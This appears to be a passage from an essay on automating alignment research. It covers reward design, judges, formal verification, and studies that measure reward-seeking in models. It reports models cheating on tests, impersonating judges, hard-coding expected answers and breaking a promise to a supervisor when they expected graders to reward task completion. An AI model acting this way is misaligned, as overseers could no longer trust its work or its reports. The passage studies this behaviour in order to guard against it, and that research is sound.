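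Theorem Labs argues that people can keep their share of this work small. In its *lf-lean* project, which translates proofs from one formal language, Rocq, into another, Lean, a person writes one program that generates a specification for every task of a given type, and machines check everything after that. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over verification by hand. The company has an interest in the result, but the reasoning is sound for translation, where the standard is always that the new version means the same as the old one. For letters of advice, one program could generate a check that each letter names the correct deadline, but not that it serves its reader well, because nobody has a general definition of serving a reader well.

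Research on "guaranteed safe AI" aims to go further by proving that an AI system's actions meet a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. For the Reyes letter, that model would have to predict how a landlord reacts to an accusation of theft. A valid proof could still rest on a wrong prediction. Formal verification therefore seems most worth alignment effort for the software around an AI model, such as scoring programs and the barriers that confine the AI, and least worth it where the specification depends on how people will respond.

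### When the most important work is the hardest to check

Even if exact checks and narrow judges captured 95% of the value of alignment research, the other 5% would still matter a great deal if it included deciding whether a new system is safe to release.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this is roughly the situation. They distinguish two kinds of task without clear criteria. They count ordinary writing among the tasks that people judge well without being able to say exactly how. On the other kind, human judgement is systematically wrong. Much of alignment research belongs to this second group, because researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm if given the chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it shows.

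Combining the evidence is especially difficult. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own. They run ten studies, each of which would miss a scheming system 20% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. All ten find nothing. If the studies fail independently, the chance of scheming drops to about 1 in 90 million. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would make them miss a scheming system, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 180.

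A narrow judge could check each of the ten studies and correctly find no error, because the mistake is in how the researchers combine them. A holistic judge could read all ten together, but if it learned from people who also overlook the shared assumption, it would probably approve the same conclusion. A more expressive reward language doesn't help when the people who supply the standard make the same mistake.

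Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. If a model is rewarded for reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the errors they notice and keeps the ones they miss. Most sciences eventually correct such errors because later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, that failure might be the release of a dangerous system.

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith suggests starting with the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate the rest. Anthropic has built agents for the first part that read the literature, propose a way to fix one fault in a model, train the model for about half an hour, and repeat this to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because it can use a benchmark, rather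 than fallible human judgment, to test whether a fix works.

That is only partly convincing, because a benchmark can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. A comment on *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science* makes this objection, urging junior researchers to understand misalignment instead of optimising proxies that someone else designed. An agent that tries many fixes and keeps the highest-scoring one is also searching for gaps in the benchmark. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some benchmarks hidden, but they still have to decide what the hidden ones should measure.

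Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research agents on projects that people completed after the models' training data ends, so that the evaluators know the results but the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, to see whether debate or another method brings the non-expert's judgments closer to the expert's. Both tests would give better evidence for deciding how to divide alignment funding than another benchmark of chatbot answers.

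Judges good enough for this work would also be useful for capabilities research. A model that can pick out promising safety experiments could probably learn to pick out promising ways to make AI more powerful, and debate training improved mathematical ability directly. Exact checks also advance capabilities, and already drive much of the progress in code and mathematics. One reason to invest in judges anyway is that capabilities research usually has quick, measurable results, as Bowkis and colleagues note, while alignment research often doesn't. Better judges should therefore help alignment more, relative to what each field has now. Nobody has measured the difference, and a company could still use the judges mainly for capabilities.

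### What any imperfect reward may teach

Two models can do equally good work in training for different reasons. One might be honest because its developers want honesty, and another because it expects its grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of behaviour reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching them.

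A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished following graders from following users by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that graders reward code in style A while users prefer style B. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy then uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the model has a grader gap of 50 points. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap.

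They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool.

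| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model looks very honest if it expects a grader to reward honesty. A good result on an honesty test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when it expects a different grader or no grader. This is a problem for both positions, because both depend on such tests to show whether a reward has worked.

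The evidence comes mostly from one run of an older model, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Training on invented documents may also change more than a model's beliefs about graders. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, points to related signs elsewhere. Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled while training Claude Opus 4.8.

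*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation with a simple mathematical model. In it, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that training covers a wide enough variety of tasks. Intuitively, working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, while task-specific tricks, such as the bugs that slipped past Zhang's leaky code tests, don't carry over.

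If this is right, one priority of the verification position could backfire, because building many more training environments to cover more kinds of work would add variety that makes reward-seeking more likely. Fewer loopholes in each environment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a model can also earn a high reward by pleasing an accurate grader.

But the quality of the reward still seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues measured a version of an open OpenAI model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat changed much less. Exploitable rewards therefore probably strengthen reward-seeking, so closing loopholes is worthwhile on the third view too.

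No good evidence yet shows which reward language is worse in this respect. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate its judge, which exact checks on the final answer would not have rewarded. But a model can also learn to look for a scoring script and write whatever passes it. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with exact checks and one with a judge, and measure the grader gap in both. Similar gaps would be the best support so far for the view that the language matters less than the optimisation.

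### Making score-seeking harmless

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems to score well. Its *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes planning for such behaviour instead of relying on preventing it. The name comes from the channel that lets excess water out of a dam safely. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers would give a model a mild wish to score well on its current task. If a flawed reward then encouraged cheating, training would strengthen this wish instead of something worse, such as a desire for power.

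After training, the developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that couldn't work out the deadline for returning Reyes's deposit would then gain nothing by bluffing, and could tell her that it didn't know. This works only if the model believes the promise and still has good motives once the wish to score well no longer affects its behaviour.

The o3 results are encouraging because changing the late model's beliefs about its grader dramatically changed its behaviour. But the proposal depends on the model trusting statements in its prompt, and Højmark and colleagues had to change those beliefs by training, partly because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test.

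Redwood also warns that the model might cheat more in training, or put in less effort once its score is guaranteed. The model might also have learned some cheating as a habit that doesn't depend on wanting a score, in which case the promise would make no difference. Redwood was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal, so for now there is reason to fund tests of the method but not to rely on it.

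More simply, developers can immediately stop rewarding only success on tasks that may be impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. If a task depends on a missing file, the model should earn credit for reporting this. A program can check whether the file is missing, so false reports needn't earn credit. For less clear-cut obstacles, such as a contradictory request, a judge would have to decide whether the report was fair.

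### Results that should move effort

Some of these disagreements depend on experiments that researchers could run now. The following results would justify moving money and people from one kind of work to another.

| Finding | Evidence so far | How effort should shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges match experts on new research proposals, and still do so after a policy has trained against them | The best model scores 60% on existing proposals, compared with 77% for experts | From collecting expert verdicts to training research models with these judges, while experts keep auditing them |
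| A critic keeps a weaker judge accurate on work that has no answer key | One successful training experiment, in mathematics | From longer rubrics to debate and to judges that check critics' claims |
| Agents trained with exact checks and narrow judges reach the right overall conclusions on completed safety projects | No direct test | From holistic judges to better tests, training environments and specifications |
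| Reward-seeking grows as quickly with accurate rewards as with exploitable ones | Training a model to cheat increased it, but nobody has compared otherwise identical runs | From improving rewards of any kind to measuring and shaping models' motives during training |
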